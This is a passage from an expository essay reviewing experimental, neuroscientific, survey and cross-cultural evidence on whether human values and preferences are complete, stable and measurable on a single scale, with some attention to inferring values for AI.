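Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that observers may narrow the possibilities by assuming instead that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time, memory and attention. This assumption can explain many apparent biases. For example, people may share inaccurate information because they are sparing with their attention. An observer who assumes this will give more weight to decisions that people made after long thought, and will try to explain a failed plan as a reasonable attempt at something the person wanted.

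On this assumption, the second account of the clarinettist looks absurd, because she would have to use her limited mental effort to work out skilfully which action was best for her and then do the opposite. The third account also fails to treat her as someone pursuing an aim.

The reply supplies an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs, so it doesn't refute them. It also has to specify people's limits and goals, or it could explain almost any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related proposal that behaviour which looks irrational now was an efficient way to pursue rewards in an ancestral environment. They think this proposal is extremely difficult to carry out, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, when the two differ.

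Even a successful resource-rational model would not establish that values reduce to a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that most such models represent preferences by numerical costs and rewards. Such a model can help an observer decide that a woman likes the clarinet rather than hates it, but the assumption that her liking for music and her wish to serve others can be measured on one scale is built into it. To test that assumption, an observer has to compare the model with one that allows gaps in her preferences, and see which better predicts choices neither was fitted to.

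### Disputes that no behaviour could settle

Suppose the chooser between music and law passes every test for a gap. She has watched both lives in full, she pays to avoid ranking them, a slight improvement to either doesn't change her mind, and she does the same a year later. This behaviour fits Raz's incommensurability, Chang's parity, Broome's vagueness and Forrester's hidden ranking equally well, so observing more of her choices would not help us decide between them. We would have to consider other things, such as how "better" behaves in sentences, whether vague words have sharp boundaries, and how much each theory leaves unexplained.

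Her description of the choice won't settle it either, since people also say "neither" about borderline cases. Even if we knew her preferences perfectly, we still wouldn't know how the careers compare in value, because her preferences may not match their value.

Records of people's behavior can't settle some questions about the source of values. For example, listeners could have learned to love string quartets in the same way and at the same time whether Haydn created a form of excellence in the quartet or discovered one. A record of who listened to what would show how the practice spread, but not whether the excellence existed before the practice began.

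## Do people's choices reveal a ranking or produce one on the spot?

Experimenters have looked for contradictions in people's preferences for more than sixty years, and they usually find some. A contradiction may come from a slip, a gap in the person's ranking, or the way the question was asked, so how often contradictions occur and in which direction matters more than whether they occur at all. Most of the experiments use gambles, cash or inexpensive goods, because experimenters can then give people what they choose.

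### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between paired gambles with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer gamble had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Later the students saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

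Someone with a single ranking should put the higher price on the gamble she would choose. But 73 per cent of the students put a higher price on the riskier gamble, which had the larger prize, in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Choosing the riskier gamble but pricing the safer one higher was much rarer, and random errors would not produce such a lopsided pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the risk, whereas people choosing pay more attention to the chances.

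These students were playing for imaginary money, and economists suspected that they had not tried hard enough. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the finding as applied to economics. When participants received a flat fee, they priced the long shot higher in 56 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the safer gamble. When they played for real money, the figure rose to 70 per cent. Plott later proposed that people discover their preferences through practice.

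A reversal might mean that the person has no consistent ranking, or that the price she gives doesn't reflect her ranking. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, distinguished these possibilities by adding a cash option. Suppose a woman chooses the safer gamble over the long shot, but prices the safer one at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. They would then have her choose between each gamble and $4 in cash. If she takes the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safer gamble, her choices are circular and no utility function fits them. If she takes the cash over the long shot, her choices are consistent and her price of $5 was too high. Only about a tenth of the reversals were circular, and about two-thirds came only from overpricing the long shot.

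So most of these participants could have had one ranking of gambles and cash, which their choices revealed and the prices they gave distorted. This supports the view that people's rankings can be recovered from their behavior, but an observer who relies on that view has to justify trusting choices over prices, since choices may also distort the ranking.

Practice also reduces reversals. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) found that after five rounds of an auction with real money, participants' bids generally agreed with their choices. This fits Plott's hypothesis. But in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found signs that people adjust their bids towards the prices they have just seen, which can make bids consistent without revealing what anyone preferred beforehand.

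### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), 55 business students looked at wine, chocolates, books and computer accessories. For each item, they first said whether they would pay a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

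The number seems to have changed how much the students would pay for the goods, but not how they ranked similar goods. This matters because a single scale has to include money as well. At a price of $30, a typical student with high digits would buy the keyboard and a typical student with low digits would not. If the digits caused that difference, the same student could have preferred either the keyboard or the $30. An observer could learn from her prices that she likes one wine better than another, but not how much of anything else she would normally give up for it.

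Later attempts to repeat the result suggest that the original effect was unusually large. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects on the prices of common goods and none on the prices of gambles. Ariely and colleagues had also asked people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated that experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined many such studies and found a moderate average effect. So arbitrary numbers can move prices, but usually by less than the gap between $16 and $56 suggests.

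### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues ran a different test in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

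Someone could have a stable ranking of faces and still miss a swap, especially if she found the two about equally attractive. The result is more direct evidence against inferring people's values from their explanations. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, reports a later experiment in which participants chose again from the same pairs. After a swap, people became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. Believing they had chosen it apparently helped create a preference for it.

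Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave 160 people a survey on a clipboard that secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after the participants had rated them. For example, a person who had agreed that the state should be free to monitor its citizens' messages might see her answer changed to agreement that it should not. When the experimenter asked people to explain their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Some people may have accepted a reversal out of haste or politeness, but that is a less likely explanation for the arguments. Still, the experiment tested opinions on general statements, and people may be more attached to the values they live by.

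### People who say that they cannot rank

None of these experiments let participants leave a pair of options unranked. Nielsen and Rigotti did. Their main sample was 639 people in the United States, who compared gambles whose outcomes depended on a dictionary's word of the day. About 40 per cent of them left at least one pair unranked, but such pairs made up only about 3 per cent of the whole sample's comparisons, so gaps look much more common if one counts people rather than comparisons. The person with the most gaps left 17 of 50 pairs unranked.

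Participants seem to have meant what they said. When a gamble appeared opposite an identical one, 93 per cent called it a tie and fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. Participants mostly reported ties between similar gambles and gaps between less similar ones. The experimenters hid some of the payments or wrote them as awkward sums for a separate group of 200, and 76 per cent of that group reported a gap at least once.

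The much higher figure of 98 per cent includes gaps that people did not report. Participants also answered the same questions without the option of reporting a tie or a gap. In 14 per cent of the cases where they had stated a definite preference, they now chose the other gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal gaps that people are unaware of, and point out that reversals were most common on the questions where other people reported gaps (the correlation was about 0.8).

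This is weak evidence that nearly everyone has gaps. Each person stated about 45 definite preferences, so someone who had a complete ranking but accidentally contradicted themselves in 6 per cent of cases would have about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.94⁴⁵) of at least one contradiction. Participants do seem to have made accidental mistakes at such rates, since they failed to prefer the better gamble in 11 per cent of the cases where one paid more whatever the word was. The correlation is also inconclusive, because a near-tie would produce both more mistakes and more doubt. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that random variation could have caused the reversals.

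Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked for a pattern that a complete ranking would not produce. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. The first urn contained a known mixture of red and black balls, which changed by five balls from one question to the next over 21 questions. The second contained 100 balls in an unknown mixture that stayed the same. In each question, participants could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device picked for them.

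Suppose a participant considers the second urn exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of winning. She should choose the second urn when the first offers less than 40 per cent and the first urn when it offers more, so she can be indifferent at most once. About half of the participants declared indifference more than once. When a sure payment replaced the second urn, hardly anyone did, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), also rules out that participants were merely distorting the probabilities.

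Some participants may have enjoyed leaving the decision to chance. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Cettolin and Riedl tested this by charging a small fee for the random device. About half of the people who used it repeatedly never paid for it, which is consistent with a gap, and about a third always paid, which is consistent with a liking for randomness. If the same proportions applied to the first experiment, about a quarter of all participants would have had gaps. Those gaps would be in their beliefs about the urn, since everyone wanted the €15.

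In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes and colleagues used headsets to avoid uncertain prizes. Students in St Andrews saw 26 menus drawn from five models, and one student in four won a headset. Some students had to choose every time, while others could defer, which cost them £1 or 50p if they won. About 35 per cent of those who could defer did so at least once, and these students deferred at nearly half of the menus on average. Among all the students who could defer, 71 per cent never contradicted themselves in the choices they made, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose.

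People who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by simulating people who chose at random from the same menus and subtracting the proportion who were consistent by chance. This reduced the advantage from 14 points to 4, with scores of 61 and 57. In a further experiment with gambles, they found no significant overall difference in consistency between the two groups.

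A personality questionnaire provides stronger evidence of gaps in people's rankings. Among students who had to choose, 47 per cent of the most indecisive were consistent, compared with 70 per cent of the most decisive. Among those who could defer, the figures were 78 and 72 per cent, which was not a significant difference. These results fit the view that indecisive people contradict themselves mainly when they have to choose between options they have not ranked.

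Estimates of how many people are indecisive vary widely with the method. Nielsen and Rigotti describe one study of choices between gambles and sure sums in which about 10 per cent of participants showed indecision, and another in which 87 per cent said at least once that they were unsure. In the second study, participants who were unsure still had to name a best estimate, so admitting uncertainty carried no penalty.

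### How many people fit one ranking

Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured how far people's choices depart from a complete ranking instead of counting the people whose choices depart at all. They asked each of 1,182 Dutch adults to divide 25 budgets between two accounts, one of which would be paid out by a fair random draw. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from budget to budget. Their index is 1 for someone whose choices all fit one ranking. The average was 0.88, so the budgets would typically have to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove the contradictions. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, so the scores seem to be related to decisions outside the laboratory.

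However, someone can score 1 without having worked out what she prefers. If she always puts equal amounts in the two accounts, her choices fit a ranking perfectly, even if she does so because she could not decide how much risk to take. A high score shows that people choose as if they had a ranking, at least when they cannot decline.

If only perfectly consistent people count as rational, the same population can look rational or irrational depending on how demanding the test is. In the gift-card experiment, also in St Andrews, fewer than 4 per cent of the students who had to choose were perfectly consistent, compared with 57 per cent in the headset experiment. The gift-card students faced nearly twice as many menus and could select several options from each. *Model-Rich Approaches to Eliciting Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) therefore looked for the model closest to each person's choices.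 Three models of stable preference explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of the 273 students, perfectly or approximately.

That result is better evidence that people's rankings are stable than that they are complete. A complete ranking best explained the choices of 63 per cent of the students whom the models explained, or a little over a third of the whole group. A stable ranking with gaps best explained the choices of another fifth of the group. About a tenth seemed to be randomising deliberately or accepting anything good enough, and roughly a third fitted none of these patterns.

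Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, also let people select several options, but came to a different conclusion about gaps in people's rankings. In the experiment, 214 people chose which of four small jobs to do for pay, such as adding numbers or checking spelling, and received up to a cent extra for selecting more of them. A complete ranking explained the choices of 40 per cent of participants, and allowing gaps explained no more. But 96 per cent fitted a model in which each person has one complete ranking and selects any option close enough to the best, with the threshold depending on the menu. Such a flexible model fits more easily with four jobs than it would with more, though Bouacida shows that it does exclude some behaviour. If the model is correct, much apparent inconsistency comes from shifts in how good an option must be for people to accept it, rather than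 from how they rank the options.

Dohmen and Gerasimou found that their 308 participants in Britain and Germany became more consistent over five rounds, without receiving feedback. In the last round, 57.5 per cent made choices that fitted a complete ranking without ties, nearly twice the proportion in the first. People also chose faster, and those who became consistent scored higher on tests of cognitive ability.

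The participants may have discovered what they preferred all along, or settled on a ranking or a simple rule while answering. Each round had only fifteen decisions, so someone's choices in the last round could fit a ranking she did not have in the first. Only about a quarter of participants made choices that fit a single ranking across all 75 decisions, even when the analysis allowed ties. Everyone saw the menus in the same order in the first round, so the experiment did not test whether a different starting order would have led people to different rankings.

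### One signal for value in the brain

Some neuroscientists think the brain puts options on a single scale. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The Root of All Value*, reviewed brain-imaging studies in which people chose among rewards such as food and money. They report that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, rises with how much a person values an option, whatever kind of option it is. They argue that the brain needs such a common currency to choose between an apple and a sum of money.

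Hayden and Niv (2021) reject the idea that the brain computes economic values in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)*. They point out that options people value more also attract more attention and call for different actions, so brain activity that correlates with value may reflect attention or action instead. They also doubt that choosing requires values. An animal that finds food on the left can learn to turn left more often without computing what the food is worth. A person can likewise compare two options feature by feature, or follow a habit, and make choices that look as if she had assigned each option a number.

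Settling this dispute would not settle whether human values are stable and reducible to one scale. Even if Levy and Glimcher are right, the signal could result from constructing a preference on the spot. A hungry person's signal for a sandwich may exceed her signal for five pounds before lunch and fall below it afterwards. Both would be on one scale each time, but there would be no lasting rate of exchange between them. If Hayden and Niv are right, people might still have a complete ranking that the brain applies without numbers.

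### From gift cards to moral values

Experiments with gambles and gift cards can refute the claim that everyone has a complete and stable ranking of everything, because a few clear exceptions are enough. They can also show that a way of asking people what they value is unreliable. If people misstate the price of a simple gamble when real money depends on it, we need separate evidence that the prices they give in surveys for a forest or a year of life are meaningful.

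But these experiments don't show how often moral values leave options unranked, or what reasons people had for their choices. The gambles all pay in money, and people may have more trouble comparing loyalty with honesty. On the other hand, people have practised some moral judgements since childhood and may refuse certain exchanges outright, which could make those judgements firmer than the prices they put on wine. Experimenters also choose options that are hard to compare, so the frequency of gaps in their studies is not the frequency in ordinary life.

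In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each person said which facts about patients should matter, then chose between two patients in three cases and explained the choices. Everyone saw two of the same cases, which the researchers picked because people in an earlier survey had often changed their answers to them. In one, a patient with a dependent would gain 10 years of life, and a patient without dependents would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 chose the patient with the dependent.

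Four people changed their minds during the interview about whether a fact was relevant. One had said that the number of hours a patient could work afterwards should not count, but later used it as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Keswani and colleagues see such changes as evidence that people construct preferences as they deliberate. But this change could equally be consistent with stable values, since the participant may have cared about quality of life from the start and only later noticed that working hours were a sign of it. Six people expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and some said that more information might change their answers, so part of their difficulty came from missing facts.

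Many participants said that giving each fact a weight best described their thinking, but they could say only which facts weighed more, not by how much. Someone whose weights lie in a range, like the person choosing between music and law in the earlier example, would say the same, but so would someone who has exact weights and cannot report them.

Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. Some of these rules still fit on one scale. For instance, one person thought it important whether a patient had dependents but did not distinguish between one and two, and a score that adds the same number of points for any dependents would represent that. Another participant's rule is harder to represent. He or she looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered the number of dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that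 "close" means within five years, and that there are three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

A and B are close in years, so the rule favours A, who has more dependents. It favours B over C for the same reason. But A and C are eight years apart, so it favours C over A. These choices form a cycle, so they do not fit on one scale, even though each applies the same two values in the same order. Amos Tversky described rules of this kind in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) and found people who followed them when choosing between gambles.

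The participant may not really choose in a circle. Someone who saw all three patients together might notice the problem and revise the rule, and three cases per person are too few to find out. The interviews also rely on people's accounts of decisions that had no consequences, and Keswani and colleagues noticed that participants often confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The experiments on choice blindness are another reason for caution, because they found that people can give fluent reasons for a moral view they did not hold a few minutes earlier.

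## How much do values change within a life and across generations?

The interviews about donated kidneys recorded what each person thought on a single day. To learn whether values last, researchers have to question the same people again, and the result depends on what they compare. Suppose three friends rate the importance of security at 2, 3 and 4 out of 6 at age twenty, and at 3, 4 and 5 at forty. Their average has risen by a point, but their ranking is the same. If the friends who gave 2 and 4 had swapped ratings instead, the average would have stayed at 3, although two of the three had each changed by two points. Someone whose ratings never change may still answer differently when she faces the same hard case twice in a week.

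### The same two patients, again and again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. Nineteen people answered enough questions to be included in the first study, and 52 in the second.

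The second study included three easy pairs, such as one in which patient A would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while patient B would gain 5 years and had none. People gave their usual answer to these at least 99 per cent of the time. On three harder pairs, on which participants disagreed with each other, they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. If someone does this 14 per cent of the time and faces a pair twice, the chance that her two answers differ is about 24 per cent, by the earlier formula 2p(1 − p). Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair.

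The best predictor of whether a person would depart from their usual answer was how close the two patients' scores were under weights that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to that person's answers. Both a complete ranking with some noise and a ranking with gaps between closely matched patients would produce this pattern. Haste does not seem to be the cause, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one. The amount of information doesn't explain the departures either, because the patients in one of the easy pairs differed in all five respects, as they did in the hard pairs.

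The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with about 74 per cent for models of two different people. The gap is small, but the comparison is uneven, because the models of different people drew on all of their sessions, whereas each same-person model drew on only one. Even for a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule without error, the models' predictions matched on only 88 or 89 per cent of pairs. So more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions could come from fitting models to few answers.

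Much the same team then ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026). It began with 1,410 members of the public and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average (extended version, 2025). Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, now with eight facts about each patient, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin would do so 34 to 38 per cent of the time, rather than half the time, because even a few tosses of a fair coin usually favour one side. On the hardest pairs, people departed from their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by answering at random.

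The fitted models also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure, giving four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
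| Steady | Changing | 49 | They did the same, but began by weighing more facts |
| Changing | Steady | 55 | They weighed many facts throughout, in much the same way |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | They weighed many facts and kept altering the weights |

These differences affected how well a machine could predict people's choices. When a neural network was trained on one person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were changeable in both respects than for people who were steady in both. For GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points. Some of this is unavoidable. If a person departs from her usual answer a fifth of the time, a program that knows her usual answer perfectly will still be wrong a fifth of the time. But in three tests out of four, errors for the most changeable group also grew as more time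 passed after the training, which random departures at a constant rate would not cause.

Keswani and colleagues call a change legitimate if it comes from reflection, experience or the adoption of new values. They think an AI should follow such changes and ignore those that come from tiredness, wandering attention or the time of day. Their results show how hard this distinction is to apply. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired of answering. People who kept altering the weights they gave to facts may not have formed a view yet, or may have wanted to treat each case on its merits. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot separate these explanations, and that future studies should also ask people for their reasons. Asking may not be enough, because the people with the steadiest answers seem to have described their own weights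 least accurately. They reported relying on more facts than their answers suggested, although the difference between the groups was only just significant.

### Passing change and lasting change

Two weeks is a short part of a life. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, which questioned groups of American adults three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They compare two models of how a person arrives at an answer. In one, she has a settled disposition U, and passing influences v push her away from it for a while:

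answer now = U + v.

In the other, each influence moves her starting point for good:

answer now = last answer + v.

If her disposition is settled, what she said four years ago is as good a guide to her present answer as what she said two years ago. If she updates, the more recent answer is the better guide. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predict the third answer, y₃, from the first two:

E[y₃] = α + β(φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁).

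Here φ is the weight on the more recent answer, and β measures how predictable the answers are overall. φ should be 0.5 if people have settled dispositions and closer to 1 if they update their views. Of 183 items, 75 showed no evidence of updating, and most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

For one item, 2,259 people said whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion, and 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If each person has a fixed probability p of saying yes, half of those who changed should keep their new answer in the third round, because the sequences "no, yes, yes" and "yes, no, no" have a combined probability of p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p), which is half the probability of a change between the first two rounds. 147 people kept their new answer, 18 more than half. Kiley and Vaisey take these 18, less than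 1 per cent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. The true number could be about 37, still less than 2 per cent, because if 37 people had changed their minds for good, half of the other 220 would also have kept their new answer by chance.

The method cannot detect a shift that moves everyone equally, because the constant α absorbs it. It does show that on a few items, such as whether one is liberal or conservative, only people under thirty updated their views.

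Longer surveys find more lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels to argue that people go on adapting their attitudes after their early years. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Lersch found lasting change on most items, but it averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Edelmann and colleagues analysed 609 items from seven panels in five countries. They set aside passing fluctuations and measured how much of the remaining variation came from people changing during the panel, rather than from differences that existed when it began. The average was less than 10 per cent, and it was close to zero for questions about abortion and civil liberties. If a woman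 of fifty changed her mind at thirty, before her panel began, this calculation treats her view as an existing difference. The result therefore shows that adults seldom change much during a panel, but not that their views were fixed in childhood.

### Basic values from youth to old age

Most of these items concern attitudes to particular matters, such as abortion or public spending. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges broader aims, which he calls basic values, in a circle. Self-direction and stimulation, which involve openness to change, lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. Power and achievement lie opposite benevolence (concern for the people close to one) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). Hedonism lies between stimulation and achievement. Someone who gives a value high priority tends to give lower priority to the values opposite it.

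Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. For each value, they correlated people's scores across years to measure how well people kept their places relative to one another. The correlation averaged 0.53 between 2008 and 2009, and 0.44 between 2008 and 2020. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 appeared within the first year, which points to imprecise answers more than to changing values. If nobody's values changed in that year, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 corrects for the imprecision and gives a correlation of about 0.83 over the full twelve years. That is high, but some people may still have changed places.

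The average importance of several values changed mainly among Millennials, the youngest generation in the study. They came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. The oldest generation's averages did not change. Millennials valued hedonism more than older generations did, and still did as they aged, so this difference looks generational rather than a phase of youth, at least over these twelve years.

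Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed German surveys of 1,209 peace activists over 18 years and 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*. Average values kept changing until about age forty, although they are usually thought to settle in early adulthood. Conservation values and concern for others rose, while the wish for success and power fell. But the general population survey measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership, so the rise there may reflect people starting families rather than caring more about order or tradition. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only the Dutch and German studies as having followed adults' values over a substantial part of life, so we know little about how values develop outside rich European countries.

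### Changed minds and new generations

A country's average can change even if nobody in it does, because young people replace the old. To separate this from changes of mind, sociologists estimate how opinion varies with the year of the survey among people born at the same time (b), and how it varies with year of birth among people answering in the same survey (c). Then

change in opinion ≈ b × years elapsed + c × change in average year of birth.

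In *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage*, Dawn Baunach (2011) applied this method to the United States, where opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 71 per cent in 1988 to 52 per cent in 2006. She attributed about two-thirds of this 19-point fall to people changing their minds and one-third to younger generations replacing older ones.

The method compares different samples of people born at the same time, so it cannot show that any particular person changed. Kiley and Vaisey used panels, which follow the same people over time, and their results suggest that many people revised their views of same-sex marriage and kept the new ones. During those years President Barack Obama, other leading Democrats and some Republicans came out in favour of it. Opinion on legalising marijuana also changed considerably, but Kiley and Vaisey found much weaker evidence that individuals had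 revised their views, and they attribute the change mainly to new generations. A value can therefore look stable in nearly every individual while the society's position changes within a few decades.

### Fairness and farming

Differences between societies show how far values can diverge over a longer period. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses the offer, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never refused low offers, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half the money.

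Henrich and colleagues found that offers were higher where people cooperated more outside the family to make a living, and where they bought and sold more in markets. These two features accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between groups, though fifteen societies is a small sample for such an analysis. Some of the variation may not come from different values. In Au and Gnau society, accepting a large gift can oblige a person to repay it on demand. Someone from Chicago might dislike such debts just as much but still accept an anonymous offer, because it creates no debt there.

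Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn argue in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013) that old farming methods still influence what people think about women's work. They tested the economist Ester Boserup's hypothesis that plough farming led people to regard the home as women's proper place. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than digging with a hoe, so men did most of the fieldwork in societies with ploughs. Alesina and colleagues found that people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs are more likely today to say that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. Women with such ancestors are also less likely to work outside the home. To check whether the plough was the cause, they compared regions suited to crops that benefit from it, such as wheat, with regions suited to crops that do not, such as millet. They found the same pattern among the children of immigrants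 in the United States and Europe, few of whom have ever used a plough.

*Understanding Persistence* (Kelly 2020) casts doubt on many studies of this kind. Neighbouring countries resemble one another in ways such as climate, religion and wealth, so a hundred countries provide less information than a hundred unrelated cases. Any two things that vary gradually across a map may therefore appear connected even if they are not. Kelly applied simple checks for this to 25 well-known studies of how the distant past affects the present. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the best-known results were no longer statistically significant.

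This criticism also applies in part to the evidence from immigrants' children. The children live in the same places, which removes differences in laws and employers, but their families' countries of origin are still clustered geographically. The evidence is therefore good support for the claim that families pass on norms about women's work after their surroundings change, but weaker support for the claim that the plough created those norms.

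### What societies share

In *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), Schwartz tested his circle with samples from twenty countries, and researchers have since used it in dozens more. They ask people to rate many values, then draw a map that places values close together if their ratings are strongly correlated. In most countries the map resembles the circle, although neighbouring values sometimes merge or change places. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi also found much agreement about which values matter most. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest.

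Schwartz's circle of values is good evidence that people in many societies find the same values hard to combine. It fits people with very different priorities, such as a young woman who puts stimulation first and a grandfather who puts security first. A correlation across a population also doesn't show that any one person has a rate at which they would trade stimulation for security.

For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' descriptions of sixty societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a display of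 dominance.

They did not find a judgement on every kind of behaviour in every society, and anthropologists may have recorded some rules more readily than others. More importantly, each judgement concerns one kind of behaviour on its own. People everywhere may approve of both helping relatives and dividing things fairly, and still disagree about an official who gives her brother a job. The findings from the sixty societies are evidence for a common stock of values, which would help an observer know what to look for, but not for a common scale for weighing one value against another.

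### New values, or new beliefs and circumstances?

People may judge something differently because they have new values, because they have new beliefs, or because the thing itself has changed. Kiley and Vaisey's highest φ, 0.95, was for confidence in the leaders of the executive branch in the 2008–2012 panel, during which Obama succeeded George W. Bush. In the panel that fell entirely within Obama's presidency, φ for the same question was 0.57. Many people in the earlier panel had presumably applied the same standards to a different president.

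Changed beliefs are harder to rule out as an explanation for growing support for same-sex marriage. Suppose a man has always thought it wrong to penalise people for what they cannot help. If he stops believing that people choose to be gay, he may start to support same-sex marriage without any change in his values. His neighbour may never have thought that being gay was a choice, but may have come to care more about equal treatment and less about tradition. Both men oppose same-sex marriage in the first survey and support it in the second, so neither Baunach's method nor a panel can distinguish the change in beliefs from the change in values.

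Researchers could tell changes in values from changes in beliefs by stating the disputed facts in the survey question and repeating it over the years. For instance, they might ask respondents to suppose that nobody chooses their sexual orientation and that children do equally well with two mothers. If answers to this question stayed the same while answers to the ordinary one changed, beliefs would explain the trend. The results would still need careful interpretation, because people also fit their beliefs to their values. Someone may come to accept a gay friend first and conclude afterwards that orientation is not a choice. Basic values and attitudes can also influence each other, although *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) reports that values generally affected attitudes more than the reverse, and that both effects were small.

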